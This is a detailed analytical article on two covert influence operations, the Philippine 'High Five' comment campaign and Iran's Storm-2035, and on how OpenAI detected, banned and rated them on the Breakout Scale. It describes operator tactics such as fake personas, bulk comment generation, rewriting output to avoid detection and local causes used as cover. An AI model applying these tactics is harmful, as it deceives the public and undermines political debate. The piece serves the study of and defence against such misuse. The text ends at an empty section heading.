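# Operation High Five and the return of Storm-2035: two influence cases in OpenAI's June 2025 threat report

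## The June 2025 report and the scale it uses to rate impact

In Operation High Five, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), people connected to a Philippine marketing company used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments, most of them praising President Bongbong Marcos or attacking Vice President Sara Duterte. OpenAI had blocked Storm-2035, a likely Iranian campaign, from ChatGPT in August 2024 and caught it again in 2025, this time writing posts for X accounts that posed as residents of the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Venezuela.

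Operation High Five and Storm-2035 were covert influence operations, organized attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts involved and rated both operations as low impact, placing High Five in Category 2 and Storm-2035 in Category 1 on a scale that runs to 6. The value of those ratings depends on what OpenAI could observe and what the scale counts.

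OpenAI released the report on June 5, 2025. It covers ten cases from about three months of investigations. Six involved influence operations, two involved hacking, one was a scam, and one was a set of fake job applications. Four of the ten likely came from China. Others appeared to come from Russia, Iran, the Philippines and Cambodia, and the job applications resembled known North Korean schemes.

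Each case has the same four headings. "Actor" covers who held the ChatGPT accounts, or OpenAI's best guess. OpenAI calls these people a "threat actor" whether they appear to be a state agency, a company or a lone malware writer, and it named no organization in most of the ten cases. "Behavior" covers what they did with ChatGPT and where they put the results. "Completions" covers the topics, slant and languages of the content ChatGPT produced, since a completion is a language model's response to a prompt. "Impact" covers how widely the content spread and what it achieved, as far as OpenAI could tell.

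### What a model provider can and cannot see

OpenAI has the prompts and completions, which nobody else outside an operation normally has. It also has signals from the accounts. In a case it named "VAGue Focus", for example, the users wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. The two hacking groups in the report used infrastructure that investigators could tie to known groups. Investigators then look for the generated text on social media, and a match connects a ChatGPT account to a public one.

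Operators also reveal how they work through the documents they ask ChatGPT to write. The people behind "Sneer Review", a likely Chinese operation, had it draft what looked like an internal performance review, with timelines, target platforms and instructions for maintaining the fake accounts. The accounts' public activity closely matched the review. Some leads come from outside OpenAI. Meta, which owns Facebook, supplied the one for a case called "Uncle Spam", and OpenAI learned of the Cambodian scam when the scammers texted one of its investigators.

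OpenAI cannot read what an operator writes by hand or with another company's model. It saw the VAGue Focus accounts polish correspondence addressed to a US senator, but it does not know whether anyone sent it. It also cannot see contracts or payrolls. One Sneer Review user claimed in a prompt to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI had no independent evidence either way. Some Uncle Spam accounts had thousands of followers, but OpenAI could not tell how many of those were real people. It can see even less of how readers responded to the posts.

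A day after the release, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that OpenAI would soon lose even this view. Schneier wrote that the models had not been good enough for such work a year earlier, and that "next year the threat actors will run their AI models locally". When operators run a model on their own machines, OpenAI has no prompts to read and no account to ban. The prediction was reasonable, since some of the China-linked hackers in the June report were already asking ChatGPT for help with local installations of models such as DeepSeek, a Chinese system that anyone can download.

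The operators were still active in 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers Chinese-origin accounts that wrote posts against American data centers, along with a cluster that OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, OpenAI called it "ironic" that people had used American AI to attack American AI, and could not determine why they had done so. A Russian campaign followed in August, and another Russian case, known as Dark Clark, in October. Influence operations are also among the abuses that Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

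Some evidence also comes from outside the AI companies. Olga Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that in July 2026 the research group INPACT found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. The invoices led to a coordinator for Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the operations of the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin.

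Schneier was wrong about the timing, at least for these groups. How many others have moved to local models is unknown, and OpenAI's cases cannot settle the question because a provider can count only the operators who still use its models. The August 2026 case suggests a middle position, in which operators use ChatGPT but run most of the operation outside it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger effort built around a fake Israel-based think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website was full of copied and misattributed academic work.

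### The Breakout Scale

People who expose an influence operation rarely know what it was trying to achieve, so they cannot say whether it succeeded. In *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Ben Nimmo therefore proposed rating operations only on where their content appeared and who passed it on, which outsiders can observe and check from the moment a post goes up. Breakout is the moment when real people outside the operation pick up its content and spread it.

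Nimmo, who designed the scale, later joined OpenAI and is the first of the five authors listed on the June 2025 report. His role in applying the scale probably helps consistency, but it also means that the ratings have had no outside check.

| Category | Nimmo's definition | A case that OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spreads within one community on one platform | Storm-2035 (June 2025) |
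| 2 | Spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | High Five (June 2025) |
| 3 | Reaches several communities on several social media platforms | International Burke Institute (August 2026), at the low end |
| 4 | Leaves social media altogether, and mainstream media amplify it | Iranian articles under invented bylines (October 2026) |
| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it | Dark Clark (October 2026) |
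| 6 | Triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None as of October 2026 |

Derek Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of OpenAI's cases rate above a 1 or a 2, at the bottom of the scale. The Burke Institute's low 3 is high by comparison. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* attributes that rating to activity on several platforms and some signs of a genuine audience.

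OpenAI words the lower categories a little differently from Nimmo. It refers to platforms and to whether real people took the content up, while Nimmo refers to communities. An operation that everyone ignores can therefore move from Category 1 to Category 2 by opening accounts on a second site. Uncle Spam posted on both sides of American arguments on X and Bluesky, and OpenAI put it in Category 2 even though most of its X posts drew few or no likes. Tech and Tariffs, which also failed to break out, stayed on one platform, and a 2026 installment of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put it in Category 1. The difference between the two ratings reflects where the operators posted and is little evidence of how much attention they received.

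As Nimmo's summary is worded, a call for violence is enough to place an operation in Category 6, the top of the scale. That test is based on the content itself, while the others are based on how far the content spread or, in the rest of Category 6, what concrete action it caused.

By design, no category depends on whether anyone changed their mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in the targets' behavior. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), however, argues that influence can only be assessed rigorously as a change in behavior, compared with a counterfactual, an estimate of what people would have done without the operation. It treats likes, views and networks as intermediate variables at best.

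This standard for the word "influence" is hard to fault, but it is of almost no use to an investigator who finds a network of fake accounts after the fact, with no comparison group and no record of what the audience believed beforehand. Investigators can still use the scale to infer that public posts hardly anyone saw or shared probably persuaded hardly anyone, but they can't use it to tell whether widely seen posts were persuasive.

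That inference only works for operations that need an audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* says the scale suits campaigns that seek virality but works less well for those that can succeed without wide exposure. The paper quotes Anthropic, which made a similar complaint in April 2025 after it found a commercial service running fake personas for clients. Anthropic said the existing scale focuses on viral moments, while some operators are trying to build relationships and settle into communities.

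In VAGue Focus, an example from OpenAI's own report, the operators posed as journalists and consultants, apparently mainly to collect intelligence. They translated offers of $2,000 an hour for an interview on US economic policy, and offers to buy classified documents. OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of Category 2 but lacked the evidence to rate the private approaches, which might have mattered most.

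### Sneer Review and Dark Clark

Sneer Review got the highest impact rating of any influence operation in the June 2025 report, though OpenAI was not sure the rating was deserved. The operators typically had one "main" account post and a string of others reply, to look like a conversation. The operation is named for the dozens of hostile comments they generated about *Reversed Front*, a Taiwan-centered game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. They followed these with a long article claiming the game had met widespread backlash.

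They also targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticized Chinese investment in Balochistan, with a TikTok video that made a false accusation about her. OpenAI counted 220 comments generated for the campaign against Baloch, and TikTok displayed 199 under the video, so most of the visible reaction probably came from the operation itself.

It is harder to judge whether the likes and views were authentic. Two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes in total, and posts by the main X account typically got around 10,000 views. The operation's two Facebook Pages had no followers. OpenAI wrote that if the TikTok and X figures were authentic, the operation belonged at the low end of Category 3, with real engagement on more than one platform. If most of the likes and views were fake, like the comments, the rating would be lower.

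Those likes might mean little. While investigating the Cambodian scam, another case in the same report, OpenAI found sellers who charge less than $10 for 1,000 social media likes, so 25,000 would cost less than $250. OpenAI did not report that anyone had bought the likes, but a purchase that small could account for the difference of a whole category.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers the Russian operation Dark Clark and an Iranian operation. Dark Clark's operators worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5. Johnson, Lautman and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) all report that rating, and Lautman and Bot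 Mutiny add that it was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted.

The rating seems to be based on one chain of events. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from a fake address in the name of the regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet then ran the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's supporters. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), this politician's response made the operation the widest-reaching OpenAI had come across.

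Another sign of reach came during protests in Bolivia, when the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, and the government issued a denial. But the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI could not accept their internal reports without checking them and had to look for evidence in the press.

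OpenAI's Category 5 rating is debatable. If a school really did stage an event because of a forged email, that looks much like the "concrete action" of Category 6. Either way, the rating reflects a politician's reaction, and nobody has measured whether Peruvians or Poles think worse of Ukraine as a result.

The rating also has little to do with how much ChatGPT contributed. Daryna Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the operators used it for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. But in most cases OpenAI did not see its models producing campaign material. The group's front organization, the Social Research Center, published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly wanted ChatGPT to help with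 reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that they were looking for a shortcut, as many people do with AI, but that in this case it helped get them caught.

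## High Five: comments for President Marcos from a marketing company

Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr. and Sara Duterte won the Philippine presidency and vice presidency in 2022 as running mates, but by early 2025 they were enemies. The House of Representatives voted to impeach Duterte in early February. According to Fortune (2025), she was accused of corruption, misuse of public funds and threatening to assassinate Marcos, among other things, and a conviction would remove her from office and bar her from politics for life. The campaign for the May midterm elections opened the same month. Those elections would fill half the seats in the Senate, which tries impeachments. Tsek.ph's *Filipino concern over online disinfo hits record high* reports that the International Criminal Court had her father, former president Rodrigo Duterte, arrested during the election season, and that concern about false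 information online reached a record 67% in early 2025.

People had reason for concern. An AI-generated video of Marcos taking illegal drugs had gone viral the year before. Chi (2025) reported in *Sara Duterte sees 'no problem' with using AI to generate support for her* that nearly a third of the altered claims fact-checkers identified during the midterm campaign probably involved deepfakes, including a speech in Mandarin that Duterte never gave. High Five was much cruder, and mainly produced text comments that seldom ran past ten words.

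### From themes to comments to sales pitches

The operators used ChatGPT to analyze social media posts about Philippine political events, especially ones involving Marcos, and to suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for many short comments on each theme, in English and in Taglish, an everyday mix of Tagalog and English.

Some of the comments called Duterte "Princess Fiona", which OpenAI took as a possible reference to the ogre princess in the *Shrek* films. Memes of the vice president as Fiona had already been going around for years, according to Beltran in *Pro-Marcos Jnr Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse*. Using a nickname that people already know helps a fake comment pass for one from an ordinary critic.

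The operators also had ChatGPT write public relations pitches and statistical analyses about the campaign. OpenAI thinks these were meant for a "presumed current client" and any future clients. The pitches described five TikTok channels set up to promote Marcos's agenda. OpenAI named the operation High Five after the five channels and the comments' many emojis and mostly cheerful tone.

Paperwork helped investigators understand the operation, as the performance review did in Sneer Review. They learned from the pitches how many channels to expect, and they found all five. They also learned from the prompts that the Facebook comments were meant to inundate the comment sections, so OpenAI could, unusually, compare the result with the plan.

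### The channels, the comments and the ABS-CBN post

The TikTok channels started posting in mid-February 2025, when the midterm campaign began (Cabalza, 2025, *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*, Philippine Daily Inquirer). Neither Marcos nor Duterte was on the ballot, and OpenAI does not mention comments for or against any midterm candidate, so the operation looks more like an effort to improve the president's reputation than an attempt to win particular seats.

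All five channels posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts then posted the generated comments on the videos. These accounts had no videos, followed nobody and typically had zero to ten followers. OpenAI suggests that the comments may have been meant to make the channels look more popular than they were.

The comments may also have been aimed at TikTok's algorithm. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organization, looked at 19 TikTok accounts that promoted Alice Guo, a politician under investigation. A specialist it interviewed said that influence operations often have many low-quality accounts share the same content to make it more visible in the platform's algorithm and to give a false impression of support. High Five's five channels with identical videos and its group of empty accounts fit that description, but OpenAI published nothing on whether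 the method worked.

On Facebook, the operators replied to news reports by mainstream outlets, which already had an audience. OpenAI found no sign that the outlets were involved. The commenting accounts typically had no friends. Their first profile pictures dated from mid-December 2024, so OpenAI thinks the accounts were probably created then. If so, they existed about two months before the TikTok channels started and well before the House voted on impeachment. The operators may have planned this campaign early, or may just have used accounts they already had.

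The operators generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN News report on Facebook, and the post received about 23,000 comments in all. Their comments made up at most about 1.3% of the total if "several hundred" means 300, or 3.9% if it means 900. These are upper limits because the operators may not have posted everything they generated.

OpenAI called the attempt to inundate the comment sections "at best, partially successful", which seems generous for this post. Few people would read all 23,000 comments, so a small number near the top could matter more than their share suggests. OpenAI doesn't say where in the order High Five's comments appeared, but most got no likes or replies, so they are unlikely to have been prominent. The operation posted at least thousands of comments across both platforms, and even the most successful ones OpenAI found drew fewer than ten replies, likes or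 shares.

The TikTok figures are harder to interpret, and OpenAI advised caution with them because so much of the commenting was fake. Each of the five channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, for a total of 30,000 to 60,000, with some people possibly counted more than once. Some videos had fewer than 100 views, while at least one had over a million.

OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025), a shortened version of the case on its website, leaves out the follower and view counts and the figure of 23,000 comments. It still includes the warning that "these figures should be interpreted with caution", which refers to the missing numbers.

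### A million views and a low rating

OpenAI put High Five in Category 2 because it found activity on several platforms but "little evidence that real people picked up or widely shared their content". A million views is consistent with that finding, since views show at most that a video played on people's screens, not that anyone shared it. The operators had already faked the comments and could also have bought views. Alternatively, TikTok may have recommended one video to many people who didn't follow the channel. The range of views, from under 100 to over a million, fits either explanation.

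Even if all the views were real, High Five would still have trouble reaching Category 3, because its Facebook comments got almost no response. Sneer Review, by contrast, seemed to have an audience on two platforms.

The rating therefore looks right by the scale's own rules, but OpenAI's published evidence for it has a gap. The single-digit figures are for comments. OpenAI gave no likes or shares for the videos, the only part of the operation with any sign of a large audience. Cabalza noted that OpenAI did not identify the five channels either, so it is hard for outsiders to look up those numbers. A widely shared video would be the best argument for a higher rating, and readers have to trust that OpenAI would have mentioned one.

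OpenAI compared High Five's comment volume with that of a Rwandan operation it had disrupted in 2024 after a lead from researchers at Clemson University. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes ChatGPT accounts, linked to individuals in Rwanda, that produced tweets praising the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front before the country's elections. Some of the operation's X accounts posted hundreds of tweets an hour. Like High Five, the Rwandan operation produced at least thousands of posts with single-digit engagement at best, a combination OpenAI considered typical of comment spam.

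High Five was rated Category 2 because it was on two platforms, though it had no breakout. The Rwandan network used only X, but its hashtags sometimes appeared among the country's top ten trends, where people who followed none of its accounts might have seen them. OpenAI rated it only "potentially" a 2 because others also used the hashtags. The party's official account, with more than 300,000 followers, posted one of them repeatedly. The Rwandan operation may therefore have had a real breakout that OpenAI could not prove.

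The Rwandan tweets also show a weakness in generating comments this way. A short text can make one point in only so many ways, so the more versions a model writes, the more they resemble each other. High Five chose themes before writing comments, which would have spread the comments over more subjects, but many would still have been similar when the operators wanted several hundred for one news post.

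The same 2024 report describes an operation praising the government of Azerbaijan. Its posts on X typically got single-digit engagement too, but OpenAI put it at the top end of Category 2 because real people sometimes replied to the fake accounts, if only to contradict them. OpenAI describes no such conversations in High Five.

### What "connected to" means

OpenAI wrote that the activity "was connected to Comm&Sense Inc", which it called a commercial marketing company in the Philippines, but it did not publish the evidence for the connection. It reported that a minority of what the accounts generated was ordinary commercial marketing material, and that this mixture was consistent with a PR firm working for several clients. That is a reason to suspect a PR firm, but not Comm&Sense in particular, so the identification depends on account information that only OpenAI has.

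The word "connected" also leaves open who, if anyone, at the company knew about the work. OpenAI did not say who paid. The government, a party, a rich supporter or an ally with their own plans could have wanted the comments. The phrase "presumed current client" also allows that there was no client yet, since a firm might build a small campaign as a sample to show buyers. Nothing OpenAI published shows that Marcos or the government ordered the operation or knew of it.

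Some of the Philippine coverage was less careful. Chi wrote that a PR firm had used ChatGPT to generate the comments, although OpenAI had reported only a connection to the firm. Edge Davao's *VP Sara* went further, saying OpenAI had flagged the firm for using ChatGPT to create fake TikTok and Facebook accounts. OpenAI reported that the operators generated text and that fake-looking accounts posted it, but not that ChatGPT had created any accounts.

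Comm&Sense had not answered the Inquirer's request for comment by June 10, 2025, five days after OpenAI released its report, and it seems not to have replied publicly since. The company's page *Numbers Don’t Tell the Whole Story* describes it as a PR agency founded in 2005 that combines data with "street-smart" instincts, and does not mention OpenAI.

The presidential palace does not appear to have responded to the High Five case either, though it often spoke about AI and false information in those weeks. *Palace to gov't officials* (Amor, 2025) reports that on June 16 the palace press officer urged government officials to be careful about what they shared online. The broadcaster DZRH reported a more relevant exchange, in which a lawmaker said he had information that the president's communications office was paying people 7,000 pesos a month, plus phone credit, to post nice comments and reactions.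 The head of the office replied that its budget had no money for this and that the support on its pages was organic. The denial was general and covered only one office's budget, so it could be true even if a private backer paid for High Five.

### Sara Duterte's response

Duterte discussed the case at a press conference in Davao City on June 16. She said other companies were doing the same work and that she knew they were being paid, but she did not name them. She saw the attacks as part of an effort to keep her out of the 2028 presidential election. According to Manila Bulletin's *VP Sara slams anti-Duterte campaign using artificial intelligence* (2025), she also took OpenAI's findings as a sign from "the universe" of what the administration was doing. That interpretation went well beyond what OpenAI had found. She did not plan to sue the marketing company, because she thought the exposure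 had humiliated it enough.

MindaNews' *VP Sara sees no problems with AI content supporting her* (2025) reports that Vice President Sara Duterte complained about a House of Representatives inquiry into fake news. The inquiry had summoned social media personalities who supported her, she said, but had never called companies like Comm&Sense.

However, Duterte said she saw nothing wrong with AI content that supported her as long as nobody made a business of it. Her brother and a senator had just shared an AI-generated video of students opposing her impeachment, which carried a watermark from Google's video generator. Chi contrasted this condition with a 2023 study published by Internews, a media development organization, which found that even political influencers who call themselves volunteers earn money from platforms' creator programs and other incentives. PressOne.PH also described Facebook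 content mills that used AI to promote the Duterte family from mid-May 2025, with videos that included a baby Sara Duterte performing witchcraft on a puppet resembling Marcos.

### The Philippine trade in paid influence

Marketers were running covert political campaigns in the Philippines years before ChatGPT. In 2018 Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes published *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, based on a 12-month study of the people behind the country's troll accounts and fake news. A summary from UMass Amherst, where Ong taught, describes the "chief architects" as professionals with day jobs, among them advertising and PR executives.

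Later interviews help explain several odd features of High Five. For *Influence Operations as Brokerage* (Gaw, Agonos and colleagues, 2025), field researchers interviewed 22 people who had done paid covert work in the 2022 Philippine elections. The study draws on earlier research that found advertising and PR firms were the main suppliers of such work during elections. The interviewees had shifted from smears to positive campaigning, such as promoting a candidate's achievements, and High Five's tone was also mostly positive. Teams worked for several political and commercial clients at once, which matches the mix of material OpenAI found.

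One of the informants, a strategist, said that operators guaranteed clients an agreed number of likes, shares and comments in return for payment. Another described sending reports to superiors to prove that the work had been done. When clients pay for a set number of comments, the comments can be worth producing even if nobody reads them. This may be why High Five's operators wanted statistical analyses as well as comments, and why they kept posting comments that got no response. That is only an inference, since no contract for High Five has come to light.

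High Five's accounts were poor by the standards of the trade. A troll manager told the researchers that he made his accounts pass as real by giving them the names and photos of people he knew and trying to build up a following of 10,000. He valued 500 accounts at about 100,000 pesos. At that rate, a hundred would be worth 20,000 pesos, or roughly $350. ChatGPT made High Five's comments easier to write, but it didn't give the accounts a history. They had almost no followers or friends, and seem to have been nearer the cheap end of the market.

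The same interviews suggest why it is hard to find out who paid. Some teams worked without written contracts, and one strategist described setting up "make believe" agencies and dissolving them after the job. Candidates deal with the operators through an intermediary, so they can deny knowing the operators. High Five's apparent link to an established company is unusual, and it was discovered because someone had used ChatGPT for both the comments and the office work.

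High Five was also small compared with what researchers have found elsewhere in the Philippines. In *Covert political campaigning*, Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (2025) identified 1,425 influencer accounts that they judged likely to have campaigned covertly for presidential and vice-presidential candidates in 2022. They estimated the cost at between $10.9 million and $27 million, depending on whether campaigns paid influencers a retainer or by the post. Influencers already have an audience, while High Five had to build or fake one. The study also found that Philippine election rules mostly limit spending on advertising and do not cover other kinds of online campaigning. The election commission required candidates to report the influencers they hired, but none complied.

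OpenAI had encountered a company involved in another country's politics a few months earlier. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts used to write comments and articles for one candidate in Ghana's 2024 presidential election, and links the accounts to a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates.

A paid operation has a reason to continue after a ban if it still has a client. Based on technical and behavioral signs, OpenAI believes the people behind High Five tried several times to regain access to its models. It did not say whether any attempt succeeded or what happened to the TikTok channels. The people behind the Rwandan network also opened new ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI banned those too. The accounts praising Azerbaijan stopped posting when OpenAI cut off their access in June 2024. Some were posting again by late August, and a few of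 the new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

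## Storm-2035: exposed in August 2024, back by spring 2025

OpenAI has reported banning ChatGPT accounts linked to Storm-2035 three times, in August 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. Storm-2035's posts consistently followed the Iranian government's interests, whereas High Five looked like a business working for a client. The wider campaign that Storm-2035 belonged to began before ChatGPT existed.

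### News sites for both American parties

Microsoft was the first to describe the operation, in *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, published on August 9, 2024. The report covers four Iranian-run websites that posed as news outlets and targeted American voters on both left and right. Nio Thinker, which started in October 2023, was aimed at liberals and called Donald Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur". Savannah Time claimed to be a trusted source of conservative news in Savannah and focused on Republican politics and LGBTQ issues, especially gender reassignment.

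The security firm Mandiant had already exposed a third site, EvenPolitics, in 2022, and Twitter, now X, removed a network of fake accounts that promoted it. Two years later the site was still publishing about ten articles a week.

Microsoft found signs in the articles and the pages' source code that the operators were copying stories from American publications and rephrasing them with AI tools. It had not yet seen much promotion of the sites on social media. The four sites were part of a campaign that dated from 2020 or earlier and had more than a dozen sites in English, French, Spanish and Arabic.

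Microsoft also uses "Storm" and a number for Russian and Chinese groups, so the name doesn't show who is behind an operation. The same report ties several hacking groups to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the country's armed forces, but calls Storm-2035 only "an Iranian network".

OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to look for the operators among its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) came out a week later, on August 16. It lists five websites: Nio Thinker, Savannah Time, EvenPolitics, Teorator and Westland Sun. The operators had used ChatGPT to write articles for the sites and short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account.

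The articles and comments were mainly about the war in Gaza, Israel's presence at the Olympic Games and the US presidential election. Venezuela, Latino rights in the United States and Scottish independence came up less often. As on the websites, the operators took both sides of the election, with one X account using #DumpKamala and another using #DumpTrump. They had ChatGPT reword some comments from other people's posts, and they mixed in remarks about beauty and fashion, possibly to make the accounts look more like real people's.

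Most of the posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2.

According to OpenAI's longer report in October, *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, and Meta connected it to an Iranian network that Meta had taken down before. OpenAI dates that takedown to December 2022, but the Meta report it links to is from December 2021.

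One of the operators also responded to Microsoft's report by asking ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI never found the article online. Perhaps the operator wanted it for a superior, since the operation had almost no evidence of impact other than bad publicity.

### Two returns, or none

The operators were back well before the June report. OpenAI's February report, *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), describes a ban on five ChatGPT accounts. All five had produced material for websites or X accounts that outside analysts connect to Storm-2035. The websites were in Arabic, Spanish and French, and the content was mostly pro-Iranian and pro-Palestinian. As Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed in Syria, the operators generated posts denying that he was unpopular.

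One of the five users also wrote for a site belonging to the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation that OpenAI and others had treated as separate. This user seems to have rewritten ChatGPT's articles before publishing them, possibly to avoid detection. OpenAI matched the two versions by using its models to compare their meaning.

Some of the users spent more time on ChatGPT preparing materials for teaching English and Spanish than on propaganda. OpenAI found this notable because investigators had previously linked Iranian operations to people with a background in teaching English. It would also fit operators who produced propaganda part-time, though OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion.

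Ciarán O'Connor, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, later examined four of the X accounts in the June case, all of which claimed to be in Belfast. *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that all four were created on August 16, 2024, the day OpenAI announced its first ban. This could be a coincidence, but more likely the operators had just lost their old accounts and opened new ones the same day. The operation had therefore probably been running since the previous summer, although OpenAI's examples come from spring 2025.

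It is harder to establish whether the same people were involved throughout. OpenAI called the June case "recidivist activity", its term for renewed use by someone it has already banned, but did not publish the evidence connecting the new users to the old ones. Both the 2024 and 2025 cases covered Latino rights, Venezuela, Scottish independence and the Palestinians, an unusual combination for two groups to choose independently.

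### A dozen tweets at a time

In the June case, the operators wrote prompts in Persian asking for tweets in Spanish or English, usually about a dozen at a time, and posted them from the fake residents' X accounts. The Persian prompts suggest a link to Iran but don't prove it, because people in other countries also speak Persian. OpenAI called the operation only "likely" Iranian.

The accounts were not very convincing. Many had profile pictures of young women whose faces were hidden behind a phone or some other object. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), the web version of the case, some of the pictures seem to have come from elsewhere on the internet, especially the image-sharing site Pinterest. A hidden face makes the person in a stolen photo harder to recognize. Each account also followed far more accounts than followed it, as happens when someone follows strangers hoping they will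 follow back.

One account that usually posted in English about Scotland suddenly posted in Spanish about Israeli airstrikes on tents for displaced Palestinians in Khan Younis. OpenAI thought this might be an operator's error. The operators produced tweets about Palestinian rights in both languages, so someone could easily have posted a Spanish one from the wrong account. If so, the same person or team was running accounts on both sides of the Atlantic.

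Many real people hide their faces, follow too many accounts or post in two languages. OpenAI had much stronger evidence because the tweets matched ChatGPT's output and these accounts posted nothing else. Someone who came across one of the accounts on X would have seen only the weaker signs.

The operators did not use every theme in every language. The last column of this table is an inference from the language and the accounts' claimed identities.

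| Theme | Language | Who the accounts claimed to be | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino rights and criticism of Trump | Spanish | US residents | Spanish speakers in the US |
| Scottish independence and criticism of the UK government | English | UK residents | Scottish voters |
| Irish reunification and the "expulsion" of the British | English | Irish residents, including four in Belfast | People in both parts of Ireland |
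| Support for Venezuela and Cuba | Spanish | Venezuelans | Latin Americans |
| Palestinian rights | Both | Various, including the Scotland-focused account | All of the above |
| Iran's military and diplomatic strength | Spanish | Latinos | Spanish speakers in the Americas |

In 2024 the operators took both sides of the American election, attacking both Kamala Harris and Trump, but every theme in the 2025 case criticizes the United States, the United Kingdom or Israel. The end of the election may explain the change, since there were no longer two candidates to set against each other and Trump was now the president whose government Iran had to deal with.

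Two of the themes help to date the posts. In one tweet, the supposed Venezuelan account said President Nicolás Maduro had described how Trump imposed tariffs on the world and called it "Liberation Day". Trump gave that name to April 2, 2025, in a speech quoted in the White House's *My fellow Americans, this is Liberation Day* (2025). Two days later, Maduro said at an event in Caracas that Venezuela was prepared for the tariffs, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Armenian news site 1lurer.am (2025). The tweet probably dates from the same few days.

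Another tweet claimed that the United States had agreed to negotiate on Iranian conditions. American and Iranian negotiators held their first round of talks in Oman on April 12, so this tweet is probably also from April. O’Connor also reproduces posts supporting Irish reunification that the Belfast accounts published on April 17. All this suggests that the operators followed the news and could turn an event into propaganda within days, which is easy with a chatbot that writes twelve tweets on request.

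### What Iran might want with Scotland

OpenAI described these themes but did not explain why Iran would promote them, so any account of the motive is interpretation. Most of them fit Iran's foreign policy, which is hostile to Israel and friendly to the governments of Venezuela and Cuba. Iran also had an interest in claiming that its strength had forced Washington into the nuclear talks, because the talks might otherwise look like an Iranian concession made under pressure.

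Iran's interest in Scottish independence and Irish reunification is less obvious. Researchers who have studied related accounts think Iran may want the division itself. Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, attribute a network with similar fake identities to the IRGC and describe it as "designed to exploit regional fault lines". A United Kingdom busy arguing about its own borders would have less attention for the Middle East, and a breakup would weaken one of Washington's closest allies.

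O'Connor makes a similar point about destabilizing the UK but also sees the Irish posts as a disguise for foreign influence. If an account calls for a united Ireland for months and then condemns Israel, its readers see an Irish person with strong views and have little reason to think of Iran. Local causes with many genuine supporters suit this disguise because the operators can copy arguments and slogans that people already use, and nothing in the posts has to be false.

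OpenAI's examples fit the disguise explanation a little better. Accounts posing as Latinos praised Iran's military power, and the account posing as someone who cared about Scotland posted about Gaza. Someone who wanted only to split up the United Kingdom would not have needed either kind of post. But the operators could easily have had both aims, or have been working through a list of approved topics.

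Genuine campaigners got no measurable help from the operation. The exposure might even have hurt them by giving opponents an excuse to dismiss supporters of independence or reunification as Iranian puppets. Such dismissals would also suit Iran if its aim was to make British politics more bitter.

### A few hundred views and a lower category

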